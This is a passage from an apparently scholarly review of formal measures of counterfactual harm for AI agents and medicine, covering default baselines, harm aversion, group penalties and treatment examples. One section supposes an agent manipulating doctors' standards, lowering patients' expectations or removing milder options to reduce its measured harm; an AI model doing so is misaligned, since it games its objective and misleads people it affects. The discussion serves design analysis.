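Beckers and colleagues see a different problem with averaging, which they illustrate with a driverless car. The chance of a fatal accident on a trip is one in a million at the speed limit and one in two million at 80% of it. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9 and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed. Maximizing expected utility also favours the lower speed. Yet in the example, most people drive at the limit and want a car that does the same,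 even after hearing the figures.

To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues borrow probability weighting from decision theory. They replace the probability of each context with a weight *w* and add up the results:

weighted harm = Σ w(P(context)) × harm in that context

If drivers treat a chance of one in two million as zero and near-certainty as one, the weighted harm is 0 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, so the car drives at the limit.

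This describes the drivers well enough but is a doubtful rule for the manufacturer. The risk is negligible for one trip, but over ten million trips its cars would have about ten fatal accidents at the speed limit and five at the lower speed. The formula also weights each context separately, so the answer depends on how finely the modeller divides them. If someone split the safe context into ten million equally likely ones by adding irrelevant details about the weather, each would be less likely than a fatal accident. A function that ignores the accidents would then have to ignore these contexts too, which would remove the harm of driving slowly from the calculation.

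People don't always neglect small risks. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that road deaths rose significantly as a result. People tend to overweight rare events they have only read about and underweight those they know from experience, although a recent bad experience can make them overweight those too. Beckers and colleagues suspect that some underweighting reflects a reasonable preference, because people accept higher risks from activities that are part of a normal life. They leave it to policymakers to decide how far to follow such habits.

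They use the same idea to explain a puzzle that the philosopher Alastair Norcross published in 1998. He considers three events:

- one person dies prematurely;
- five million people have moderate headaches;
- five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death.

Norcross thinks most people would make three judgments that form a circle: the death is worse than the headaches, however many there are; the headaches are worse than the risk; and the risk is worse than the death.

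However, the risk comes from different sources in his stories. He compares the headaches with the risk of driving to the pharmacy for painkillers, and the single death with the risk from a poisonous gas that threatens a city. Beckers and colleagues argue that people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas. The stories therefore involve two different risks, so there is no circle.

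That is a plausible account of how people reach these judgments, but it doesn't justify them, because each risk causes five deaths on average. It also doesn't explain why no number of headaches could be worse than a death. If a headache does any harm, enough headaches will add up to more harm than a death.

### Who bears the harm

Adding up harm across people can give a different answer from adding up utility. In one example, a healthy person called Billy walks past a hospital where five patients will die unless each gets a different organ. Maximizing total utility seems to favour killing Billy for his organs. Beckers and colleagues take as the default that everyone stays in their current state of health. They conclude that taking Billy's organs harms him and that leaving him alone harms nobody.

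This works only if the patients' default is no better than dying. Each of them would have lived if the hospital had taken Billy's organs, so leaving him alone is a but-for cause of their deaths. If a patient's default is to be alive, however ill, then leaving Billy alone harms five people and killing him harms one. But if the default is as low as death, someone who murdered one of the patients in their last hour might count as doing no harm.

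Totals also don't show how harm is distributed across groups. Two policies might each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most of us would judge them differently if the people harmed by one were a random sample and those harmed by the other all belonged to a poor minority. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the modeller list the groups that a policy shouldn't single out. The policy's score is the sum of everyone's weighted harm, plus a penalty α if the average harm to some listed group exceeds the population's average by a margin β.

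Suppose all 1,000 victims come from a listed group of 2,000 people. The group's average harm is 0.5, compared with 0.01 for the population, so with β = 0.1 the policy scores 1,000 + α. Under the random policy, everyone has an expected harm of 0.01 and the score is 1,000. The listed groups could be ethnic or gender groups, the residents of a neighbourhood in the path of a new motorway, or every set of up to five people.

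With a large enough α, any policy that spares the listed groups ranks above any policy that doesn't. If every available policy harms some listed group, the penalty cancels out and only the sums matter. This happens in the hospital case if the patients' default is to be alive. In a fairly large town, Billy and the five patients are both small groups that would suffer far more than average, so the penalty doesn't protect Billy. The penalty is also the same size for one group as for several, so a policy that already singles out one neighbourhood for harm can single out another without increasing the penalty.

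Beckers and colleagues suggest that the penalty explains why a single death seems worse than any number of headaches, since the person who dies is a group of one. But for any fixed α, enough headaches would outweigh the death. To prevent this, the designer would have to know the population size and set α accordingly.

### A range between harm and benefit

Richens and colleagues use a single default to separate harm from benefit, while Beckers and colleagues prefer an interval with a lower limit d_h and an upper limit d_b. Utility below d_h is a harm, utility above d_b is a benefit, and anything in between is neither. If acceptable tips on Alice's bill ran from $15 to $25, leaving $10 would harm the waiter and leaving $30 would benefit him. Leaving $16 or $24 would do neither, even though the waiter would get $8 more from the larger tip.

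An agent that looked only at harm and benefit would ignore the difference between a $16 tip and a $24 one, so a designer who wanted it to prefer the larger tip would have to include utility in the objective separately. The definitions of Richens and colleagues avoid this problem because expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the change in expected utility from the default. With an interval between d_h and d_b, the two are not always equal. Setting d_h equal to d_b restores the single baseline, which Beckers and colleagues consider normal in cost-benefit analysis.

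### Can an agent compute it?

Deciding whether an act caused harm is DP-complete, and so exactly as hard as deciding whether one event actually caused another. Solving a problem in DP means determining whether one thing exists and another does not. For causation, there must be an alternative to the act and a set of facts to hold fixed that together change the outcome (AC2), and no smaller part of the act may suffice (AC3). With 30 variables besides the act and the outcome, there are about a billion possible sets of facts to hold fixed. Calculating the amount of harm is complete for the corresponding class of problems whose answer is a value instead of a yes or no.

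Beckers and colleagues don't expect this to be a major obstacle in practice, partly because the but-for test is often enough and doesn't require a search for facts to hold fixed. But the test isn't enough for the two treatments, because it assigns both a harm of 0.16.

Richens and colleagues think the definition can't be used in most of machine learning because of the search it requires. Real clinical decisions involve many more variables than their small model of continuous drug doses, and often a sequence of actions. They point out that people use machine learning in such settings precisely because nobody can check every possibility. Their own definition compares each action only with the default. Li and colleagues likewise compare only two actions at a time in their work on reinforcement learning.

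Better algorithms have narrowed the gap somewhat. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) introduced approximate methods that work beyond yes-or-no variables and let the user trade accuracy for speed. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first algorithm that provably finds every actual cause of an outcome and reports no false ones. It works backwards through the equations from the outcomes that didn't occur and collects every combination of values that could have produced them. To test a possible cause, it checks whether any of these combinations fits the actual context and the facts held fixed, so it doesn't need to try each alternative act.

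Woydt and colleagues say that the lack of such a method had blocked attempts to grade harm. That seems too strong for an agent that only wants to know about its own act, since it doesn't need a list of all the other causes. Their backward step could still help such an agent by showing whether any alternative leads to an outcome above a given utility. But the worst case remains exponential, and they demonstrated the algorithm on random models with yes-or-no variables and at most 15 nodes. An agent would also have to repeat the calculation for every context it considered possible.

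The objection from continuous variables is weaker than it looks. Although nobody can list every dose of a drug, an agent that can search for a good dose can use the same methods to search for the best alternative in a given context. The result would be approximate. Because the formula takes the largest harm over all alternatives, a search that misses the best one underestimates the harm of the agent's own act.

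## What to compare with: the dispute over defaults

Both ways of measuring harm need a baseline, and somebody has to choose it. There are four main candidates:

- doing nothing;
- the standard or expected policy, such as a clinical guideline;
- the best available action;
- a level of well-being, such as full health.

Richens and colleagues could use any of the first three as a default action. Beckers and colleagues use the last as a default utility, and also compare against every alternative in the model.

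### Golf clubs, tips and a rare allergy

Three cases from Beckers and colleagues distinguish the candidate defaults. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. A diner leaves no tip, either in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, or in a European country where nobody expects one. A doctor prescribes the standard medication, and a very rare allergic reaction leaves the patient much worse off than the original illness did.

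| Baseline | Clubs not given | No tip, United States | No tip, Europe | Allergic reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | no harm | no harm | no harm | harm |
| Standard or expected policy | no harm | harm | no harm | no harm |
| Best available action | harm | harm | harm | harm |
| Level of well-being, set for each case | no harm | harm | no harm | harm |

The bottom row matches what most people would probably say. Using doing nothing as the default gives the wrong answer for the American waiter. Using the standard policy gives the wrong answer for the allergic patient, and using the best available action gives the wrong answer for Robin and the European waiter.

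But a default level of well-being gives the right answer in these cases only because we set it separately for each one: having no clubs, receiving the customary tip, receiving no tip, and the patient's original condition. A default action chosen case by case works just as well: keeping the clubs, leaving the customary tip, leaving nothing, and withholding the medication. The cases therefore count against using one fixed rule everywhere, and both groups agree that no such rule exists. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and expect reasonable people to disagree about it. Richens and colleagues see the ability to choose the comparison as an advantage.

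Both groups also show how a small change in the story can reverse the verdict on the clubs. In Richens and colleagues' version, a shop clerk fails to hand over clubs that the customer has already paid for, so the default is to hand them over and the clerk does harm. In Beckers and colleagues' version, Batman is a professional golfer and Robin is his caddy, who has received new clubs at the start of every season. Habit is a more awkward basis for a default than payment, which gives the customer a clear claim, because an employer who was once generous can then do harm by stopping, while one who never gave anything can't.

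Even "doing nothing" can be unclear. If Batman had already ordered the clubs for delivery to Robin, he would have to act to keep them. For a self-driving car at full speed, doing nothing could mean holding its course or switching itself off.

### The two treatments under three defaults

The two-treatment example shows how much the choice of default action matters. This table gives the expected harm of each option, with each row using a different default action in Definition 3.

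| Default action | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Each figure is the share of patients who die under the option but would have lived under the default. The top row repeats the earlier figures.

If treatment 1 is the default, treatment 2 harms all allergic patients except those who are resistant to treatment 1 and not robust (6% + 4% + 6% = 16%). Withholding treatment harms the patients who are neither robust nor resistant to treatment 1 (24% + 6% = 30%).

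With treatment 2 as the default, treatment 1 harms the patients who are resistant but neither robust nor allergic (16%), and withholding treatment harms all those who are neither robust nor allergic (24% + 16% = 40%).

So withholding treatment is harmless in the top row and the most harmful option in the other two. The choice of default also changes the harm in an individual death. Richens and colleagues consider a patient who dies after being left untreated, either by a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1 or by a bystander with no duty of care. For the doctor, the default is treatment 1, which would have saved 30 of every 50 patients who die untreated, so the harm is 0.6. For the bystander, the default is to do nothing, so the harm is zero, even though only the duty differs between the two cases.

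The table omits the best available action because "best" can mean best on average or best for each patient in hindsight. The two treatments are equally good on average, so neither is the best in that sense. In hindsight, the harm is 0.46 for no treatment and 0.16 for either treatment, as in the earlier comparison with every option.

A serious drawback of that baseline is that a harm-averse agent ranks actions exactly as an agent that ignored harm would, whatever its λ. No action can do better than the best action in hindsight, so the cut-off at zero in Definition 3 never applies, and expected harm is the best achievable average utility minus the action's own. Here the best achievable survival rate is 96% and the action's is 80%, so its expected harm is 0.16. Penalizing harm therefore penalizes low expected utility a second time.

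### Can the default action do harm?

Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent that takes the default action never causes harm. Following the guideline is the obvious default for a doctor, so the definition implies that the doctor who set off the allergic reaction did no harm, although the patient was plainly harmed.

Richens and colleagues reply that the default is a baseline for measuring harm, not a standard for what a doctor should do. If treatment 1 were withdrawn, treatment 2 might well be the right prescription, and its harm compared with no treatment would still be 0.1. When someone asks whether a drug harmed an allergic patient, the right default is no treatment, whatever the guideline required, because the question is about the drug.

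A default can also be random, and then following normal practice can still cause harm. Suppose half of all doctors give treatment 1 and half give treatment 2. Compared with a random choice between them, each treatment has an expected harm of ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.08.

The reply works for someone judging an act afterwards, who can repeat the analysis with a different default. But an agent that maximizes harm-penalized utility has only one default built into its objective. It incurs no harm penalty for taking the default action, or for anything else the default policy includes, such as delegating a task. If treatment 2 is the default, the agent can kill a fifth of its patients without any penalty beyond the lost utility.

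Theorem 1 implies that the agent departs from the default only for an action whose expected benefit is more than 1 + λ times its expected harm. When λ is very large, the agent takes the default action unless it finds an improvement that harms almost nobody. The default is therefore a norm in practice, because it largely determines what a cautious agent does.

### If treating nobody harms nobody

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues criticize using no treatment as the default. A doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody, so withholding treatment would be preferable to treatment 2, contrary to medical practice.

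That conclusion holds for an agent that only minimizes harm. The agents that Richens and colleagues define maximize harm-penalized utility, which also counts survival, so they prefer treatment 2 to no treatment when λ is below 3.

However, Richens and colleagues used λ = 100 in their study of the antipsychotic drug. At that value, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.2, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. If treatment 1 weren't available, the agent would give no treatment and let half of its patients die, rather than use treatment 2, which saves four fifths of patients. The objection therefore fails against moderate harm aversion but succeeds against the strong aversion that Richens and colleagues recommend for doctors.

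Making treatment 2 the default would solve this problem, since leaving patients untreated would then score 0.5 − 0.4λ and the agent would treat them at any positive λ. But the agent would incur no penalty for the 10% of patients who die of the treatment and would have recovered without it. The measure of Beckers and colleagues does better here. With only these two options, it assigns a harm of 0.40 to no treatment and 0.20 to treatment 2, so even an agent that only minimized harm would treat patients, and the measure would still count every death from the allergy.

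### Where a default utility miscounts

Richens and colleagues give two counterexamples of their own. In one, Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and steals $50. Eve takes pity on him and gives him $50, so he ends up with the $1 he started with.

The natural default is $1. Bob isn't below it, so condition H1 fails and Alice did him no harm. To get a different answer we have to raise the default. If Alice hadn't stolen anything and we hold Eve's gift fixed, Bob would have had $51, so with default *d* the harm is

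max{0, min(d, 51) − 1}

This equals $50 only if the default is at least $51. If Alice had stolen $500 and Eve had replaced it, the default would have to be at least $501. A default that rises with the size of the theft can't be something Bob was entitled to expect beforehand.

Richens and colleagues get the right figure by using direct harm, with stealing nothing as the default and Eve's gift held fixed. Total harm under their definition is zero, because Eve would have given Bob nothing if Alice hadn't robbed him. Their definition therefore also depends on choosing the right set of paths.

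Beckers and colleagues could measure Bob's well-being just after the theft, when he is $50 below the default. But the modeller would then have to decide when to measure, and measuring too early can also give the wrong result. For example, a successful operation would count as harmful if we assessed the patient just after the first incision.

The other counterexample changes the golf clubs case. Alice can give Bob her clubs but has no obligation to. Unknown to Alice, Eve plans to rob Bob, but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Alice keeps her clubs and Eve robs Bob. Let Bob's utility be 0 if he is robbed, 1 if he is left alone without clubs, and 2 if he is left alone with them.

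Eve's robbery has to count as harm, so the default must be above 0, and 1 is the natural choice. If Eve hadn't robbed Bob, his utility would have been 1, so she did him min(1, 1) − 0 = 1 unit of harm. If Alice had given him her clubs, his utility would have been 2, so by keeping them she did him min(1, 2) − 0 = 1 unit of harm, the same amount as Eve.

The difficulty is that a default utility belongs to the victim and applies to everyone who affects him. Bob is entitled not to be robbed by Eve, but he isn't entitled to Alice's clubs. A default action belongs to the agent, so Richens and colleagues can give Alice and Eve different defaults, in which Alice keeps her clubs and Eve leaves Bob alone. Letting the default utility vary with the context doesn't help, because Alice and Eve act in the same context. If we let it vary with the act as well, we have to decide what each of them owed Bob,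 which is what a default action specifies.

A default utility works better in the allergy case, where the patient ended up badly off even though the doctor did everything anyone expected.

### The baseline problem in philosophy

Philosophers face the same problem when they say that an act harms someone who would have been better off "had it not been performed". Norcross (2005), in *Harming In Context*, proposed that the context of a conversation determines what the act is compared with. He developed the idea in a 2020 book, *Morality by Degrees*, which Eggleston (2025) summarizes and criticizes in *Some Acts Really Harm*.

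Norcross first rejects comparing how well off a person is after an act with how well off they were before it. A doctor gives a terminally ill patient a treatment that causes suffering, but less than the illness would have caused by then. The patient is worse off than before, yet the doctor helped. AI designers have met the same problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) warns that comparing the environment with its starting state could penalize an agent for changes it didn't cause, and instead compares each action with inaction at that step.

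Norcross then considers comparing an act with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In his example, a woman finds a row of buttons numbered 0 to 99. If she presses nothing, a stranger will suffer agony. Button 99 reduces the pain slightly, each lower number reduces it further, and button 0 prevents it altogether. She presses 99. Compared with doing nothing, she benefited the stranger, but Norcross thinks she clearly harmed him. Comparing with what would have happened if she had been absent also implies that she benefited him.

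Another option is to compare the act with the closest possible world in which the agent doesn't perform it. Norcross imagines that Bobby Knight, a basketball coach known for his temper, chokes a woman, and that he would have attacked her more violently if he hadn't taken anger-management classes. On this comparison, he benefited her. The worse an agent's character is, the more easily its acts count as beneficial. Eggleston agrees that this rules out the closest-world baseline. The same problem should also rule out measuring an AI agent's harm against what that agent would otherwise have done, because bad training would then lower the standard.

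Norcross concludes that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and that people's concerns and expectations in a conversation help determine which alternative is appropriate. For example, suppose a man's father leaves him half of an estate that he would have inherited whole without a will. If people are discussing the man's plans for the money, it can be true to say that the will harmed him. If they are discussing how badly he treated his father, it can be true to say that the will benefited him.

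Eggleston defends the comparisons with inactivity and absence. He thinks that pressing 99 did benefit the stranger, though only a monster would choose it. He supports this by reversing the example. Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure, and Angela presses a button that takes a little of it away. She harmed him, even though she could have taken all of it. Eggleston also doubts that a good account should let extra options, such as buttons that would make the stranger's pain worse, change the verdict on pressing 99.

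Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that button 0 would remain the appropriate comparison in almost any conversation, because pressing it is just as easy. He adds that Eggleston's two baselines can conflict. Suppose someone else nearby would have pressed 0 if the woman hadn't been there. She benefited the stranger compared with her doing nothing, but harmed him compared with her being absent, so at most one of the baselines can be right. The same conflict arises for a deployed AI agent whenever a person or another system would have done the job in its place.

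Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, finds it difficult to specify the appropriate alternative and prefers a contrastive view, on which we evaluate an act against other options. Richens and colleagues similarly think that we can't answer whether an act was harmful until someone supplies a comparison. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, argues that appealing to context or contrast does not save the comparative account.

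In the button case, a harm-averse agent presses 0 under every default. When only one person is affected and the agent knows what each action will do, harm-penalized utility always rises with that person's utility, so the action that is best for them scores highest. The default affects the agent's choice only when an action may leave someone better off in some contexts and worse off in others, or when it helps one person at another's expense. The disagreement between Norcross and Eggleston therefore matters more to a court assessing an act afterwards than to an agent choosing one.

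### Is failing to benefit a kind of harm?

Some philosophers accept that Batman harmed Robin by keeping the clubs. Feit (2017) argues in *Harming by Failing to Benefit* that such cases are harms, which he calls preventive harms. Feit and some other defenders of the comparative account also suggest that harm should have a smaller role in moral theory than philosophers usually give it. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that Feit's defence fails. If failing to benefit someone is as much a harm as injuring them, it is hard to see why an agent should give harm the extra weight λ.

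Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise a different problem for the comparative account. It allows an act that would harm someone to leave her much better off than an alternative that would benefit her, which they think is impossible. Suppose a benefactor could give Ann $100, $90, $10 or nothing. If he hadn't given $90, he would have given $100, and if he hadn't given $10, he would have given nothing. On this account, giving $90 harms Ann and giving $10 benefits her.

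In *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits*, Feit objected that the argument by Carlson and colleagues relies on "backtracking", which means supposing that earlier events would have been different if the act had been different. He also thought that defenders of the account could reject the group's condition by appealing to plural harm, which several events cause together. The group rejected both points in a 2024 reply.

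The formal definitions avoid the problem because the baseline stays the same for every option. Under Definition 3, an act in a given context harms a person only if it leaves them with less utility than the default action would have, and benefits them only if it leaves them with more. A harmful act therefore can't leave someone better off than a beneficial one. A fixed default utility has the same effect.

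Other philosophers have tried to define harm without comparing acts. Elizabeth Harman holds that one harms people by causing them pain, disease, disability, death or other bad states. Richens and colleagues object that stealing half of someone's lottery winnings is arguably harmful, although the victim is not left in a bad state. On Matthew Hanser's event-based account, people suffer harm when they lose a basic good or are prevented from gaining one. Richens and colleagues object that this account doesn't attribute the harm to anyone. In their investment example, it would treat Alice's losses the same whether the assistant or the market caused them.

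*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* keeps the comparison but counts only the alternatives relevant to the person's interests in that situation. A designer who adopted it would still have to specify which alternatives are relevant.

### Who sets the default for a deployed agent?

Whoever writes an agent's objective sets its default, but the people the agent affects may want a different one. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses an automated system to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate than human readers overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family says a human would probably have found it. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

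Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default. If the hospital is right, many of the system's mistakes won't count as harm. The hospital's argument would also grow stronger as more hospitals adopted the system, because human reading would no longer be standard practice. The family's comparison would be as informative as before, but fewer people would regard it as the normal one.

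Psychology offers some evidence about the defaults people use. Beckers and colleagues describe an experiment by Rigoli and colleagues in which people offered gambles with the same payoffs and probabilities chose differently in low-value and high-value settings. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the setting changed people's default utility, whereas Rigoli and colleagues thought it changed the utility function itself. In either case, the experiment shows how people's standards adapt to their circumstances, but it doesn't establish what others owe them.

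If standards adapt, an agent may be able to change them. The default action in Definition 3 is a fixed input that the agent can't alter, but a designer might instead define it as something in the world, such as "the usual treatment" or "what the customer expects". Suppose the only options are treatment 2 and no treatment, λ is 5, and the default is whatever most doctors at the hospital do, which is currently nothing. The agent gives no treatment, which scores 0.5, because treatment 2 would score only 0.3. If the agent could persuade most of the doctors to switch to treatment 2, giving that treatment would score 0.8. The treatment would kill just as many patients as before, but the penalty would disappear, so an agent that planned ahead would have a reason to change the standard.

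A default utility can create a worse incentive, which is to lower people's expectations. If patients expect full health, keeping them stable on medication when a cure was available counts as a harm of 0.5. If the agent persuades them to expect nothing better than being stable, the measured harm falls to zero, although they are no healthier. An agent could also reduce its measured harm by getting customers used to poor service.

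One safeguard is to fix the default in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price AI agents' actions for insurance. Each action has a "safe default", the least committing action that serves the same intent. The contract specifies how to find it, so the operator can't pick a more favourable comparison after seeing the price.

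This prevents the operator from switching the rule, but the default still depends on the agent's intent, its history and the actions open to it. If an agent sets out to delete a customer's files, the rule, read literally, would compare its action with the mildest way of deleting them rather than with leaving them alone. An agent could also influence the comparison by removing its milder options beforehand.

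A designer could go further and freeze the default itself, for example by using the clinical guidelines in force before deployment. That removes the incentive, but the guidelines will go out of date.

Updating defaults also carries risks, even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, each new standard treatment passes a comparison with the previous one, but at least two thirds of patients do worse on the last treatment than they would have with none. No treatment would also pass a comparison with that last treatment, so an agent that chose which comparison to run next could make any of the three options the standard.

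## Whether counterfactual harm should guide decisions: the dispute in medicine

Whatever the default, a harm-averse agent needs a reason to give a harm more weight than an equally large benefit. Statisticians disagree about whether doctors have one. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl think doctors do, because medicine's first rule is to do no harm. They want a doctor to consider both the probability that the patient would recover only with the treatment (benefit) and the probability that the patient would recover only without it (harm), and they give harm more weight.

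Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that the doctor should compare the recovery rates of similar patients with and without the treatment, and choose the option with the higher rate. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, take the same side, which they call the interventionist approach. This approach uses the outcomes of each intervention separately and does not depend on what would have happened to the same patient under both.

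Pearl had argued earlier that doctors should ask counterfactual questions about harm. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), Tian and Pearl imagine a Mr. B, who survived a disease without a certain drug and is now considering taking it for pain. Only 2 in 1,000 users died in an observational study, but those users chose the drug and may differ from him. Tian and Pearl think he should ask how likely a patient who survived without the drug would have been to die with it, because his own survival is evidence about him that the death rate among users doesn't reflect.

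### One rule with different values of λ

Mueller and Pearl don't state a decision rule, but Dawid and Senn, and later Beckers and colleagues, read them as suggesting this one:

treat if P(benefit) > (1 + λ) × P(harm)

An agent that maximizes harm-penalized utility follows the same rule when the only outcomes are recovery and death and the default is no treatment. With λ = 0, this is Dawid and Senn's rule, because benefit minus harm equals the difference in recovery rates.

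In the 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues describe the medical debate as a simpler version of their own dispute with Richens and colleagues. They think Mueller and Pearl's rule has the problems of using but-for causes and taking no treatment as the default, while the rule of Mueller and Pearl's opponents has the limitations of maximizing expected utility. They add that all sides discuss one patient at a time, although health policy usually affects groups.

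An example that Dawid and Senn take from Mueller and Pearl shows the possible downside of a positive λ. In a trial, 49% of treated men and 21% of untreated men recovered. In an observational study, where men chose for themselves, 70% chose treatment, and men who chose it and recovered made up 49% of all the men in the study. That equals the recovery rate in the trial's treated group, which also included men who would have refused treatment if given the choice. So none of the men who would have refused can have recovered when treated. The same reasoning applies to the untreated men.

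| | Share of men | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Would refuse treatment | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The treatment therefore benefits 49% of men and harms 21%. Women had the same recovery rates in the trial, but their observational data imply that the treatment harmed none of them.

Dawid and Senn suppose that a doctor requires benefit to be more than three times as likely as harm, which means λ = 2. For men, the probability of benefit is 0.49, which is less than three times the 0.21 probability of harm, so the doctor treats no men, and 21% recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to call this ethical. Sarvet and Stensrud similarly object that, for fatal diseases, more people in general die under the counterfactual policy.

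The claim about deaths is correct, but it follows directly from what each policy maximizes. No policy based on the same information can save more people than one that maximizes survival. Anyone who gives harm extra weight has already accepted some loss of life to avoid killing people who would otherwise have lived. The example shows how large that loss can be.

It also suggests that asking each man what he would choose is a better policy. If the doctor treats only those who want treatment, 70% recover and the treatment harms nobody. Dawid and Senn say it would be better to observe such facts about the patient than to infer probabilities of harm from them. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud argue more generally that the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm if both use the same information. Here, the interventionist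 can see that treating men who would refuse lowers their recovery rate from 70% to zero. But agreeing that there is harm doesn't settle how much weight the harm should have when the doctor can't tell the patients apart.

Better information would also help more than harm aversion in the earlier example of two treatments. If doctors could test for the allergy, they could give treatment 1 to allergic patients and treatment 2 to everyone else, and 96% would survive instead of 80%.

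Combining a trial with observational data is risky, however, because the patients in the two studies have to be alike. Dawid and Senn cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, whose two sub-studies followed nearly identical protocols. Patients in the two sub-studies still differed in important ways at the start, and their outcomes differed even when they took the same drug.

### What a trial reveals about harm

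As the two treatments showed, a trial on its own usually gives only a range for the probability of harm. If a share *p* of patients survive with the treatment and a share *q* without it, then

max{0, q − p} ≤ P(harm) ≤ min{q, 1 − p}

Richens and colleagues suggest the upper limit as a bound for an agent without a causal model. The lower limit is above zero only if the treatment lowers the survival rate, in which case the treatment must harm at least enough patients to account for the drop.

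For both earlier treatments, the range for the probability of harm is 0 to 0.2, although the true values are 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The probability of benefit is always 0.3 higher, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

Dawid and Senn's deeper objection is that there may be no true value to find. If chance partly determines whether a patient recovers, there may be no fact about what would have happened to that patient under the other treatment. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, still define harm in such models, treating a patient's two possible outcomes as independent once all the causes are fixed. A useless treatment then counts as harmful. If a patient has a 50% chance of recovery either way, there is a 25% chance that they would recover only without the treatment. Watson and Beckers conclude that a λ chosen for deterministic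 models is stricter than intended in nondeterministic ones.

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil illustrated a similar problem with Russian roulette, in an example that Koch and colleagues discuss. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose the more dangerous gun is the default, the two guns' results are independent, and a death caused counts twice as much as a life saved. Switching to the safer gun has a 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 probability of saving the player and a 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 probability of killing a player who would otherwise have lived. Doubling the second figure makes it larger than the first, so under this weighting the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

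Koch and colleagues reply that the same preference can be sensible in another case with the same numbers. Suppose 5/6 of defendants don't reoffend if a judge releases them without bail, and 6/7 don't if the judge demands cash bail. A judge might still prefer release, because bail would cause some people to reoffend who otherwise wouldn't. This answers the charge that the preference is always absurd. But the roulette player has no reason to care which gun would have spared them, since the difference is pure luck. Harm aversion makes more sense when something lasting about the person, such as an allergy, explains why the action hurts them.

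### Using the upper bound

Watson and Beckers point out that the upper bound is sometimes enough to reach a decision. Benefit equals harm plus the difference in recovery rates, so the rule above is equivalent to

treat if P(harm) < (difference in recovery rates) / λ

The agent can treat without knowing the exact harm if λ is less than the difference in recovery rates divided by the upper bound on the harm.

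For both earlier treatments, this limit is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. An agent that knew the mechanism would use treatment 1 at any λ and treatment 2 at any λ below 3. With λ = 2, an agent that relies on the bound gives neither treatment, and half of its patients die instead of a fifth. With λ = 100, that agent would treat patients only if the upper bound were below 0.003.

The bound also doesn't affect how the agent ranks treatments. For a given *q*, the bound never falls as more treated patients die, so the agent always ranks treatments by survival rate, as Dawid and Senn would. The penalty only makes the agent more reluctant to leave the default.

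Further data or assumptions can lower the bound. Watson and Beckers add figures from a hypothetical observational study to the trial that had recovery rates of 49% and 21%.

| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound on harm | Limit on λ |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0.21 | 1.33 |
| Trial and observational data | 0.16 | 1.75 |
| Same data, if treatment never lowers any patient's chance of recovery | 0.115 | 2.44 |
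| Same data, if treatment never prevents a recovery | 0 | none |

The assumption in the third row is weaker than the one in the fourth because it allows for bad luck. A treatment that raises someone's chance of recovery from 40% to 60% can still be followed by a failure that wouldn't have happened without it. At λ = 2, the weaker assumption is enough to justify treatment. In another example, Dawid and Senn used observational data to show that harm could remain uncertain, anywhere between 0 and 0.12. Watson and Beckers reply that those data justify treatment at λ = 2, because the limit on λ is 0.28/0.12 = 2.33.

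Data can contradict the weaker assumption but can't confirm it. Treatment 2 violates it, because patients who are robust and allergic go from certain survival to certain death. The trial's survival rates don't reveal this, and an agent that made the assumption would wrongly conclude that these patients don't exist, though they are the ones it most needs to worry about.

### Three ways to manage tuberculosis

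The cases so far have had only two possible outcomes. With more than two, comparing treatments by counterfactual harm can produce a circular ranking, as in Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example. Their hypothetical patients have latent tuberculosis, which may later become active. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from worst (1) to best (6).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
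|---|---|---|
| A: no treatment | 1/6 die within a year (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| B: strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
| C: weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

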